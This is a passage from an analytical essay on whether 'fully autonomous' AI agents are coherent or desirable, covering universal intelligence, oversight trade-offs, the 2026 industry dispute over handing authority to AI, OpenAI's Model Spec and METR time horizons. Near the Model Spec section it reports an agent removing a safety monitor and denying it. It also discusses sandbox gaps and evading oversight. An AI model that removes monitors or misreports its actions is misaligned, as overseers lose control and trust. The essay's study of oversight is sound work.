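*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses an environment of this kind, in which the first action leads to "heaven" or "hell". *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives another example. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each one, "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player is answering yes every time, but a player who says yes to the thirteenth is shot. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have survived, so the best choice given what a player knows can still be the wrong one.

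Ordinary work has milder versions of the same problem. Suppose a pollster calls a random sample of voters, 70% of them answer, and 60% of those who answer support a new bridge. Anywhere from none to all of the 30% who didn't answer could support it too, so support among all voters is between 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% and 42% + 30% = 72%. Calling a million more people in the same way wouldn't narrow that range.

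Dominitz and Manski, two economists who study such gaps, explain that only a different kind of data, or an assumption about the people who didn't answer, can narrow them. They quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting". They also see no sign that the current kind of AI will be better than people at finding credible assumptions. This judgement about present systems could soon be out of date, though the arithmetic will still hold.

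So no advance in engineering could produce an agent that succeeds at every task anyone could describe. But no human could earn the full reward in both worlds either, so the example doesn't count against definitions that require only what a skilled person could do.

### The best possible all-rounder

If no agent can succeed everywhere, which one does best overall? Legg and Hutter proposed a way to answer this. They begin with an informal definition, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

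Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

The agent is π, a rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, such as a game, a puzzle or a job. The sum, Σ, runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so simpler environments count for more. The weighted total, Υ(π), is the agent's *universal intelligence*.

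The weights must be unequal because equal weights on infinitely many environments can't add up to 1. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

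In the two-button example, the weights break the tie. If the shortest program for world A is 20 bits long and the one for world B is 21, success in A counts twice as much as success in B. An agent that presses left therefore scores higher across the two worlds than one that presses right, even though it gets nothing in B.

The scores seem sensible in easy cases. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it is excellent in one complicated environment and useless in the rest. A crude program that mostly repeats whatever has earned it rewards before scores higher. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had already defined, scores highest. At every step, it considers all the computable environments that fit its experience, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward from then on.

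Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate, for every environment, the length of the shortest program that describes it (K). A search can keep finding shorter programs without ever establishing that the latest one is the shortest. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable, which means roughly that estimates can approach the true score, but nobody can know whether they have reached it. The measure is therefore hard to turn into a practical test.

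AIXI complicates the argument about incoherence. Its definition describes a definite ideal without using a list of jobs or a reference human. A formula can therefore define the set of tasks without a person choosing them, which is another reason to doubt premise 4. But AIXI can't do everything either. Leike and Hutter note that every agent scores below 1, since the set includes environments that give no reward whatever the agent does. The best possible general agent is therefore a coherent idea, but an agent that can do everything is not.

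Even the first depends on the choice of programming language, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. For Kolmogorov complexity alone, the choice matters little, since translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits. Leike and Hutter proved that no similar guarantee holds for AIXI. In another language, world B might have the shorter program, and the ideal agent would then press right.

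One much more extreme example is a set of starting weights, or *prior*, that puts 99.9% of the weight on a single heaven-or-hell environment. An agent whose first action happens to lead to heaven then scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001, however able it is otherwise. If the weight moves to the mirror-image environment, the ranking reverses.

Another example is the dogmatic prior, which gives heavy weight to a world where any departure from some fixed routine brings zero reward forever. AIXI then sticks to the routine as long as the routine's expected reward doesn't get too close to zero. Because it never departs from the routine, it never discovers that the penalty doesn't exist. With a suitable prior, even doing nothing ranks as almost the most intelligent policy.

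Leike and Hutter call these priors unnatural, but in 2015 they knew of no accepted way to pick a natural one. A partial remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI does better with a good exploration method, such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one of its hypotheses at random and acts for a while as if it were true. Exploring helps an agent that can recover from its mistakes, but not one that gets only one try. Leike and Hutter also warn that thorough exploration can require actions that the agent expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

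Dominitz and Manski reject the appeal to Occam's razor because they know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They may be right about simplicity, but anyone who learns from experience has to favour some patterns over others, so some weighting of possible environments is unavoidable. The idea of a greatest general intelligence becomes definite once someone has chosen those weights, just as "all conditions" does when someone specifies the driver.

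### No free lunch, and a question no program can answer

Two well-known results in mathematics can look like proof that no machine could do all human work.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for search and optimisation in the 1990s, state that all methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. A similar result holds for prediction. Suppose a program has seen the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence, 0 and 1, and has to guess the third. If all three-digit sequences are equally likely, the first two digits carry no information about the third, and any guess is right half the time.

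These theorems show that no method is best without some assumption about which problems will come up. They show very little about work, because jobs aren't an even sample of all possible problems. Next month's invoices will look a lot like this month's, and an agent can rely on that just as a bookkeeper does. If the theorems ruled out a machine that does every human job, they would also rule out the humans who do those jobs now.

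The other result is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that some problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly in every case. The best-known example is whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. If a program, H, always answered this correctly, a programmer could write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text. D then runs for ever if H answers "stops", and stops if H answers "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, whatever H answers about D is wrong, so H can't exist.

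Taken literally, "all tasks" therefore includes at least one that no software can do. In a footnote, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel associate the last level of their goal-complexity scale with "undecidable problems". If an agent had to solve such problems in general to reach that level, none could, but they may have meant only that goals at this level are hard to classify.

This limit seldom matters in practice. Programmers judge every day whether particular programs will stop, and when they can't tell, they rewrite the program or set a time limit. An agent can do the same. No professional has a method that works for every program, so an agent doesn't need one to meet the human standard.

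### Refunds or taxes?

A scale needs a way to rank agents as well as a highest level. Suppose one agent handles an online shop's refunds in 30 countries, and another prepares tax returns in one country. The refund agent covers more places, but the tax agent probably has to deal with more law, so it isn't clear which has the wider scope.

If scope means the set of tasks and conditions in which an agent works unaided, then one scope is clearly wider than another only if it contains the other. An agent that did both jobs would have a wider scope than either of these two agents. But neither of them can do any of the other's work, so ranking them requires a judgment about how many countries should count as equal to a tax code.

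Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a Waymo car at A.4 for autonomy and G.2 for generality. They rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older language model with access to tools, lower for autonomy, at A.3, but higher for generality, at G.3.

A greatest scope would be one that contains all the others. If the full set of tasks is fixed, the greatest scope is that set. If people can always add another task, there is no greatest scope, just as there is no largest whole number. Even when the set is fixed, there may be no agent that can do every task in it. For example, one agent may be able to master world A and another world B, while no agent can master both.

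Leike and Hutter proved an extreme version of this. They showed that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. For any agent, even one that does nothing, and any rival that behaves differently, there is a "buddy environment" in which the agent is rewarded forever and the rival gets nothing from the first point at which their actions differ.

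Agents with different strengths can be ranked only by choosing how to combine their scores. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes to score agents separately on several families of tasks, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and to set a threshold in every family for each level. If there are three families and the threshold is 60 out of 100, an agent that scores 61 in each passes, while one that scores 95, 95 and 55 fails. Hendrycks and colleagues instead add the scores, which would put the second agent ahead by 245 points to 183. They warn that a total can mislead, since a system with 90% overall might have no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. Both methods give a scale with a definite top, but they can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

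### Stronger AI doesn't settle the question

None of this depends on AI being weak. In late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

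The two-button example still counts against a last level, because even a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis has no better than an even chance of pressing the right button. Anyone who had argued that there can be no last level because machines can't do original mathematics would have had to give up that argument this autumn.

Progress matters much more for the human-relative definitions, because an agent could meet one of them. It would have to be good enough at every task that counts, and excelling at some tasks is poor evidence of competence at the others. AI has now proved conjectures that no specialist had been able to prove, yet the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, also from 2026, could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them, something a competent office worker can usually do.

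### A verdict on each reading

- *Unattended* is coherent, and plenty of software already works this way. It becomes contradictory only if it means that no human may be involved in any task, including the task of getting someone's consent.
- *Uncontrollable* is coherent too, as long as it is clear who has lost control and what means they have. A worm can be beyond the reach of its author and still be within reach of someone who could disconnect every infected machine.
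- *All-task* has two meanings. An agent that succeeds at every task anyone could describe is impossible, because of the two buttons and Turing's proof. An agent that can do every remote job a skilled professional could do in 2026, with no more help than the professional would need, is a coherent idea, and none of these arguments puts it out of reach. Showing that somebody had built one would raise the same sampling problems as Level 5.
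- *All-condition* divides in the same way. Within a single job it is the easiest of the five to define well, since the job fixes the tasks and an ordinary practitioner fixes the conditions. "Every condition whatever" again includes worlds A and B.
- *Goal-setting* is coherent if it means that an agent adopts goals nobody gave it. It isn't coherent if the agent has to choose all its goals, because choosing between goals takes some standard, and the agent can't have chosen its first standard by means of an earlier one. That first standard has to come from its designers, its training or chance.

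## Whether fully autonomous agents should be built

Hardly anyone objects to Level 5 cars on principle, though people doubt that a company could build one, prove it safe or make it profitable. With such a car, a blind woman in a rural county could get to her dialysis appointment in the snow without asking a neighbour for a lift. She would still decide whether to go and where. In SAE International's example of a Level 5 vehicle, the user enters a destination and the car drives there. Robotaxi passengers can already have the car pull over before the end of a ride, and the definition of Level 5 allows this too. The car may delay handing over the controls, but only until it is safe to do so.

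On some scales for AI agents, "fully autonomous" means that nobody can oversee the agent. An agent at the highest level would therefore remove the kind of authority that a Level 5 car leaves with its passenger and operator. The car would give someone who can't drive more control over her life, but the agent would reduce a person's say over what is done in his name.

### Mitchell and colleagues' case against

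In their 2025 paper "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed," Mitchell and colleagues argue against building agents that can write and run their own code beyond the limits people have set. Their main premise is that the risk to people grows as users give up control. To support it, they weigh what people gain and lose in safety, privacy, trust and other values at each level of their autonomy scale. Safety worries them most, because a threat to someone's life affects everything else that person values. They recommend stopping short of the last level and keeping people in control.

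"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" gives an example from 1980, when American warning computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people checked one warning system against another and discovered the mistake. A system with the authority to launch missiles on its own might have started a nuclear war because of a computer fault.

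Feng and colleagues, who cite the paper, list some less dramatic harms. An agent may fall for a scam or leak private information. People who leave their work to agents may gradually lose their skills and the habit of thinking critically. It also becomes harder to trace who is accountable for what an agent did.

The premise that giving up control increases risk isn't true of every machine. Waymo's passengers give up all steering and braking, and by the company's figures its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets. Handing over the driving seems to have made those trips safer. But Waymo kept the power to take its cars off the road, and used it in November 2026 when several of them got stuck in San Francisco's flooded streets.

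"Control" in the premise therefore covers both taking part in the work, which the passengers gave up, and oversight, which the company kept.

### Agents that need no help but can be stopped

Suppose an agent is tidying a company's customer database and starts deleting good records by mistake, at 1,000 an hour. The damage is roughly

records lost = records deleted per hour × hours until someone stops the agent.

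If an employee checks every hour, the company loses at most 1,000 records. If nobody checks for eight hours overnight, it loses up to 8,000, and if nobody can stop the agent, the company loses them all. Requiring approval in advance would make such mistakes rarer, while oversight limits how long each one lasts. A company with hourly checks and a good backup could reasonably let this agent work without asking for approval.

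Payments are different because an agent can send $50,000 to a fraudster in a second, too fast for any supervisor to stop it. A spending limit or a person's approval before the money leaves helps. The missile alarm is an extreme case of the same problem, since nobody can recall a missile by switching off the computer that launched it. It is a strong argument for requiring human approval before an irreversible act, but it has little bearing on an agent that drafts reports.

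Mitchell and colleagues' argument therefore applies to agents that people can stop but whose mistakes are fast and permanent. It is much weaker against agents whose mistakes are slow and easy to undo.

They could reply that people may have the power to stop an agent but not know when to use it. After an agent has kept a firm's books for five years, perhaps nobody there knows enough accounting to notice that they are wrong. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears something similar for whole societies, that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore." This is a serious objection, and an off-switch doesn't answer it. The firm would have to keep somebody who can check the books, which costs money and removes part of the reason for using the agent.

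### What constant approval costs

The first argument for more autonomy is that it saves time. If the programmer's overnight coding agent needed her approval before running each command, it would stop a minute after she went to bed and wait until morning.

Delay can also lead to deaths. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this point in November 2026 about driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei considers more AI agency in such tasks "clearly desirable in many cases", though his view of them is mixed. If a drug would save 12,000 people a year, each month spent waiting for an unnecessary signature means 1,000 more deaths. But some signatures are necessary, and drug testing rules exist partly because companies once sold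 harmful drugs.

Requiring an agent to ask for approval constantly can also make oversight worse. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent sends its supervisor 500 requests a day, that one in every 1,000 is harmful, and that each request takes two minutes to read properly. Reading them all would take almost 17 hours. If the supervisor has two hours, she can read 60 and must either keep the agent waiting or approve the other 440 unread. If she picks the 60 at random and approves the rest, she will see only 12% of the harmful requests, or about one every 17 days, and she may well stop reading before she sees the first.

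Suppose the company instead lets the agent take routine steps without approval and sends her only the 60 riskiest requests, such as payments, deletions and emails to strangers. If these include 80% of the harmful ones, she has time to read them all and sees a harmful one every two or three days. She sees nearly seven times as many harmful requests as before, even though the agent asks for approval far less often.

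This works only if the company has a good rule for picking the 60. Leaving the choice to the agent is risky if it judges when to ask as badly as the agents in *Agents of Chaos* did. The remaining 20% go through without anyone seeing them, so the company still needs logs, spending limits and a way to undo mistakes.

### A stronger model doesn't need a freer role

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make separately from its capability and surroundings. On this view, agents need not become more autonomous as models improve, though people often assume they will. In the running example, the model, the tools, the computer and the user's request stay the same, and only the user's role changes.

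In the most restricted version, the user plans the research and runs the searches, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises what the user finds. At the next level, the user and agent share a plan and a document, and the user can take over at any moment, for instance if the agent starts inventing references. At the level after that, the user can pause the agent and ask for changes, but can no longer freely edit its work.

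A developer might restrict the role of even an excellent agent. Someone learning Spanish gets little practice if the agent does all the translating, and in high-stakes work an organisation may need a person who can answer for each decision. But a weak agent can safely run without supervision on a simple task.

Capability and autonomy aren't completely separate. A capable agent can do useful work at any of these levels, but a weak one left alone with a difficult job mostly fails, so capability limits how much autonomy is worth having. Developers are also under pressure to use all the autonomy they can get. Feng and colleagues note that benchmarks mostly measure how accurately an agent completes tasks by itself, and think this is probably part of why developers keep automating. Restricting an agent also works only if the restriction holds, and a stronger model may find a gap in a sandbox that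 a weaker one would have missed.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want oversight to vary with an agent's autonomy, because identical rules would either burden harmless agents or be dangerously lax for the rest. They consider full autonomy an undesirable goal unless the system's effects are contained, its capabilities are limited, and it is robustly aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people intend, even in unfamiliar situations.

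Some useful machines come close to meeting these conditions. Nobody can correct or stop a space probe while it is behind a planet and out of radio contact, but it has a narrow job and there is nobody nearby to hurt. The time lock on a bank vault is uncontrollable on purpose. Even the manager can't open the vault before morning, so a robber gains nothing by threatening her. If the lock fails, the worst likely result is that the bank can't get at its cash for a while.

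A general agent could hardly meet the third condition, because an agent that can do every remote job a skilled professional can do isn't limited in its capabilities in any ordinary sense. For general agents, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's position is therefore close to that of Mitchell and colleagues, though it still allows probes and time locks. The first condition is also odd when the container is a sandbox. Whoever maintains the sandbox can usually shut it down, so the agent is still under someone's control even if its user can do little.

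### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 several AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should give to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would safely hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often publicly advocated human control of AI, and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

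Executives at other companies had been speaking against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Castro reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month.

Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Mills that the view she described was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, and that not all of them think it is good. Someone can expect a handover and dread it, so a report that employees think it "will" happen is weak evidence that they want it. Mills reports both "will" and "should", but Ball's remark is a reason to treat them as separate claims.

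Castro reports that Amodei answered the same day. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He complained that the Axios report had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task from beginning to end. Even for tasks, he said, it might make sense to slow or stop automation where it threatens severe job losses, or where AI develops more powerful AI without adequate human supervision. Axios stood by its report.

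He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (quoted in Mills). *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. Whatever their motives, the two sides state similar positions. Amodei, Altman and Wang all reject giving AI authority over society, and all three work for companies that sell or develop systems to do more of people's work.

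The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. His distinction fits some of them. In February he said people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", which could mean only letting a machine drive or read a scan. The distinction fits less well with a 2024 essay where he described an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. That would be a form of governing, although he offered it as one possibility and wrote that the systems' judgements could derive from human values. He has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

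The line between doing a task and governing isn't always clear. A city might let an AI system time its traffic lights. If the council has decided that buses come first, the system is doing a task. But if the council says only "keep the traffic moving", the system has to decide whether forty people on a bus matter more than ten drivers. The council has then handed over a small political choice, perhaps without noticing.

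Supporters of a handover often use self-driving cars as their example, according to Mills. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less or not at all. That is a good argument for handing over the dynamic driving task, but not for handing over the choice of destination or the power to take unsafe cars off the road. This kind of evidence is also hard to apply to other decisions. Statistics can show who drives more safely because nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths per mile is better. People disagree about what a fair distribution of income is, so no record of past performance could show that a machine is better at choosing one until they settle what "better" means.

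### What OpenAI asks of its models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight".

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) reports that the revised Model Spec has a new section on oversight and correction, which no instruction in a conversation can override because it has the highest priority in the document. The model must cooperate when people with the proper authority monitor, evaluate, correct, replace or shut it down, and it must obey an instruction to pause or abandon a task. It must not hide relevant information, obstruct correction or evade monitoring, whether people are trying to control it or future models. The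 previous version, from August, already said models should not make avoiding shutdown a goal, but it had no separate section on cooperating with oversight.

The section also states that the model's judgement can be wrong even when the model is confident, and that it doesn't override legitimate decisions by the people responsible. A model that disagrees should raise its concern through a proper channel, if there is one. The drawback is that sometimes the model will be right and the people will be wrong. But if a model could refuse correction whenever it was confident, oversight would fail when the model was confident but mistaken, which is when people need oversight most.

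In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the new section. He also points out a rule that a model must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step, which matters for agents that can assign work to other agents. In an example he quotes, a user wants to send an angry email. The model can mention that the user might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision.

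The Spec is less strict about how much a model may do before asking permission. Users can now override the principle of limiting and reporting side effects, which used to have the highest priority, but a large, unexpected side effect still needs explicit and specific permission. OpenAI's earlier *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company does not want its models to autonomously pursue the goal of benefiting humanity. Of the five meanings of "fully autonomous", the Spec therefore accepts unattended work, rules out uncontrollable agents and leaves very little room for agents to set their own goals.

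All this describes what OpenAI intends. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that only using the models can show how well they comply, and OpenAI admits that they "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Companies therefore also need limits that work whether or not the model follows written rules, such as a sandbox or an account with little money in it.

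### "Can't" and "shouldn't"

People confuse "unattainable" with "undesirable", largely because "fully autonomous" can refer to either an agent's abilities or its freedom from control. When carmakers said that Level 5 would never happen, they meant that it was too hard or too expensive. Mitchell and colleagues argue instead that fully autonomous agents would be undesirable. Their argument makes sense only if such agents are possible, because nobody needs to argue against building something impossible.

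The most dangerous kind of full autonomy is also one of the easiest to achieve. A developer can make an agent uncontrollable by leaving out the controls and letting it copy itself, as people who write computer worms have done for decades. The agent doesn't have to be good at anything. An agent that does every remote job to a professional standard is much harder to build, but it would bring most of the benefit. Mitchell and colleagues' argument doesn't rule out this kind of agent as long as people can still stop it in time.

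Judging how much control an agent needs by its ability alone leads to mistakes in both directions. A manager who sees an agent make errors in the accounts may decide that full autonomy is impossible and controls can wait, although an error-prone agent with access to the bank account needs them now. Another manager may let a model work unsupervised because it has proved a famous theorem, without asking what it might do with the company's money or whether anyone would notice in time.

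## Describing an agent's autonomy by its limits

A manager can decide how much to let an agent do without knowing how close it is to full autonomy. Robotaxi companies describe a Level 4 service by who drives and where, not by how close the cars are to full autonomy. A description of an agent can likewise state the human's role, such as approving every action or checking a sample each evening, and the agent's scope, meaning the tasks and conditions in which it should work unaided.

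Each part is misleading without the other. "Runs unsupervised" could describe a backup script or an agent that pays invoices, and "handles refunds" could mean sending the money or only drafting a letter about it.

### What a scope statement has to fix

The roads, weather and speeds in a car's operational design domain (ODD) mostly don't apply to software, so an agent needs a different list. Here is one for a hypothetical online shop that lets an agent settle refund claims.

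| What to fix | The refund agent |
|---|---|
| Human's role | Staff check a sample of decisions every day and can pause the agent |
| Tasks | Refund claims for goods bought from this shop |
| Tools and accounts | Order records (read only), the refund system, the shop's customer email |
| Data | Names, addresses and past orders, but no card numbers |
| Money | $200 a claim and $20,000 a day |
| Running time | Ten minutes a claim |
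| Reversibility | The shop can cancel a refund for 24 hours before the money leaves |
| People affected | The customer who made the claim |
| At the limit | The agent passes the claim to a member of staff, with its notes |

A limit of $200 a claim wouldn't stop a fraudster who sent in 300 claims for $199 each, worth almost $60,000, so the shop needs the daily limit as well. Data needs one limit on what the agent can read and another on where it can send it, because an agent that reads salaries is more dangerous if it can also email strangers. The 24-hour delay on payments helps only if somebody checks the refunds in that time.

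Liu and colleagues score most of the same things in their framework for sorting a company's agents by risk. Their twelve dimensions include the agent's authority to act, the systems it can reach, how many people a mistake could harm, and whether anyone can undo it. They also include how much the agent remembers between sessions and whether it controls other agents, neither of which is on the refund list. Control over other agents matters a great deal if an agent can hand a task to one with a higher spending limit. Liu and colleagues recommend reassessing an agent whenever its abilities, tools or setting change.

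### Raising the limit from $200 to $500

Suppose the shop gets 10,000 refund requests a month. Of these, 8,600 are within the agent's scope, and it gets 0.5% of them wrong, which is 43 errors. Staff handle the other 1,400. The shop is thinking of raising the limit to $500 a claim, which would add 600 requests. These are harder, and the agent would get 4% of them wrong, or 24. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

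The agent's coverage would grow by 7%, from 8,600 requests to 9,200, but its errors would grow by 56%, from 43 to 67. A manager who looked only at the overall error rate might miss this, because that rate would rise only from 0.5% to 0.7%. The decision affects only the 600 new requests, which have an error rate eight times that of the old ones.

Is it worth it? That depends on what the staff would have done with the same 600 requests. Say a person costs the shop $5 a request and gets 2% of these larger claims wrong, and each mistake costs $300. The agent would save 600 × $5 = $3,000 in wages. It would also make 12 more mistakes than the staff, which would cost $3,600, so the shop would lose $600 a month. In general, widening the scope pays if

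cost of a person per request > (agent's error rate − person's error rate) × cost of an error.

Here the left side is $5 and the right side is 0.02 × $300 = $6. If a better model cut the agent's error rate on these claims to 3%, the right side would fall to $3 and the shop should raise the limit.

The shop may not have to wait for a better model if it sets different limits for different goods. Suppose 400 of the 600 requests are for unopened goods, where the agent makes 4 mistakes, and 200 are for damaged goods, where it makes 20. Its error rate on unopened goods is 1%, lower than the staff's 2%, so the shop gains $8 a request. On damaged goods the rate is 10%, and the shop loses $19 a request. It would make sense to set a limit of $500 for unopened goods and $200 for everything else, which would gain the shop $3,200 a month.

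The shop has to estimate these error rates before it raises the agent's limit. It could have the agent draft decisions on the larger claims for a month while staff make the real ones. With 24 errors in 600 drafts, the true rate is probably between about 2.4% and 5.6%. Raising the limit for all goods pays if the rate is below about 3.7%, so one month of drafts wouldn't show whether to raise it.

The shop doesn't need to define a final level to do this. It compares the agent's current scope with a slightly wider one that contains it, so it doesn't have to rank agents that do different jobs. The shop could keep raising some limits and lowering others for years without deciding what a fully autonomous refund agent would be.

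The formula assumes that every error can be given a price. That is reasonable for a refund sent to the wrong person, but much less so for a mistake that hurts somebody outside the company or that nobody can undo. For those mistakes, a fixed prohibition may be better than a calculation.

### Scoring capability and permission separately

The shop's agent might be perfectly able to handle a $500 claim and still not have permission to. Staff at the oil company ExxonMobil have built a method around that difference. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, give each agent two scores. The capability score runs from C1, for a tool that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, for a system that could run a whole operation. The permission score also has five steps:

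- *A1*: a person starts every task.
- *A2*: the agent gives advice and people act on it.
- *A3*: the agent acts, under supervision.
- *A4*: people set the goal and the limits but don't watch each step.
- *A5*: people set policies in advance, and the agent makes decisions within them.

Reviewers first score capability, which sets the highest permission level the agent could have. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they choose a lower one. An application that is too risky even at A1 has to be redesigned.

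One of the company's agents finds gaps in the data from drilling sensors, works out what caused them and starts jobs to fill them. The reviewers rated it C4 for capability but only A3 for permission, because a badly run job can corrupt other data without anyone noticing. Another agent helps engineers who go through about 20,000 field reports a year. It was rated C3 and A2, so it only gives advice. A supervisor can review a database job and often reverse it, but nobody can easily undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

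The company can later move an agent up or down a step without retesting its abilities. This is the method's main advantage over a single scale, which seems to imply that a more capable model should have a freer role. The two deployments show that a company can use the method, but not that doing so prevents harm.

A weakness of the permission scale is that it combines scope with the human's role. As that role shrinks from A1 to A5, the work grows from a single task to a whole organisation. SAE International similarly merged two axes when it numbered the driving levels. A script that copies photographs every night does one small task with nobody involved, and no step on the scale fits it. Its capability is C1 at most, which would limit it to A1, where a person starts every task. Yet Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tight scope. A permission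 score with a separate scope statement would allow for this freedom.

### METR's time horizon

Some researchers already measure agents on scales that have no last level. The best known is the *time horizon* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as a way to measure the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can do by how long they take a human expert. The scale has no top because tasks can always get longer.

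METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, most of which are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, for example, the task counts as a two-hour task. The agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

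ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* × ln(*h* / *t*).

Here *b* measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When a task takes *h*, the right side is zero and the agent succeeds half the time.

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, and the horizon shrinks fast as the required rate rises. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Putting both into the formula gives *b* ≈ 0.8, and the same curve would put the 99% horizon at about half a minute. That figure is only an extrapolation, because METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Still, the refund agent is right 99.5% of the time on its small claims, and a 50% horizon gives the shop little help in deciding which claims the agent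 can handle.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. It is not the length of time an agent can work alone, since agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person. It also doesn't cleanly separate the tasks an agent can do from those it can't. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a rule that let it do "anything under two hours" would have been a poor scope statement.

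The 2026 values are much higher and much less certain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote in March that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, up from about 5 hours for the model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the uncertainty to the set of tasks, because the newest models could complete nearly all of them. That leaves too few failures to show where an agent's success rate drops to half.

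METR had enlarged the task set in January, but METR (2026) noted that even the larger set had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. Since May, METR has warned that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on that set. The choice of statistical method also matters more for longer horizons. When METR corrected a modelling mistake, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

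METR's update of 20 November 2026 added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace it would grow tenfold in a year. The title of METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", so the ceiling still seems to be a problem.

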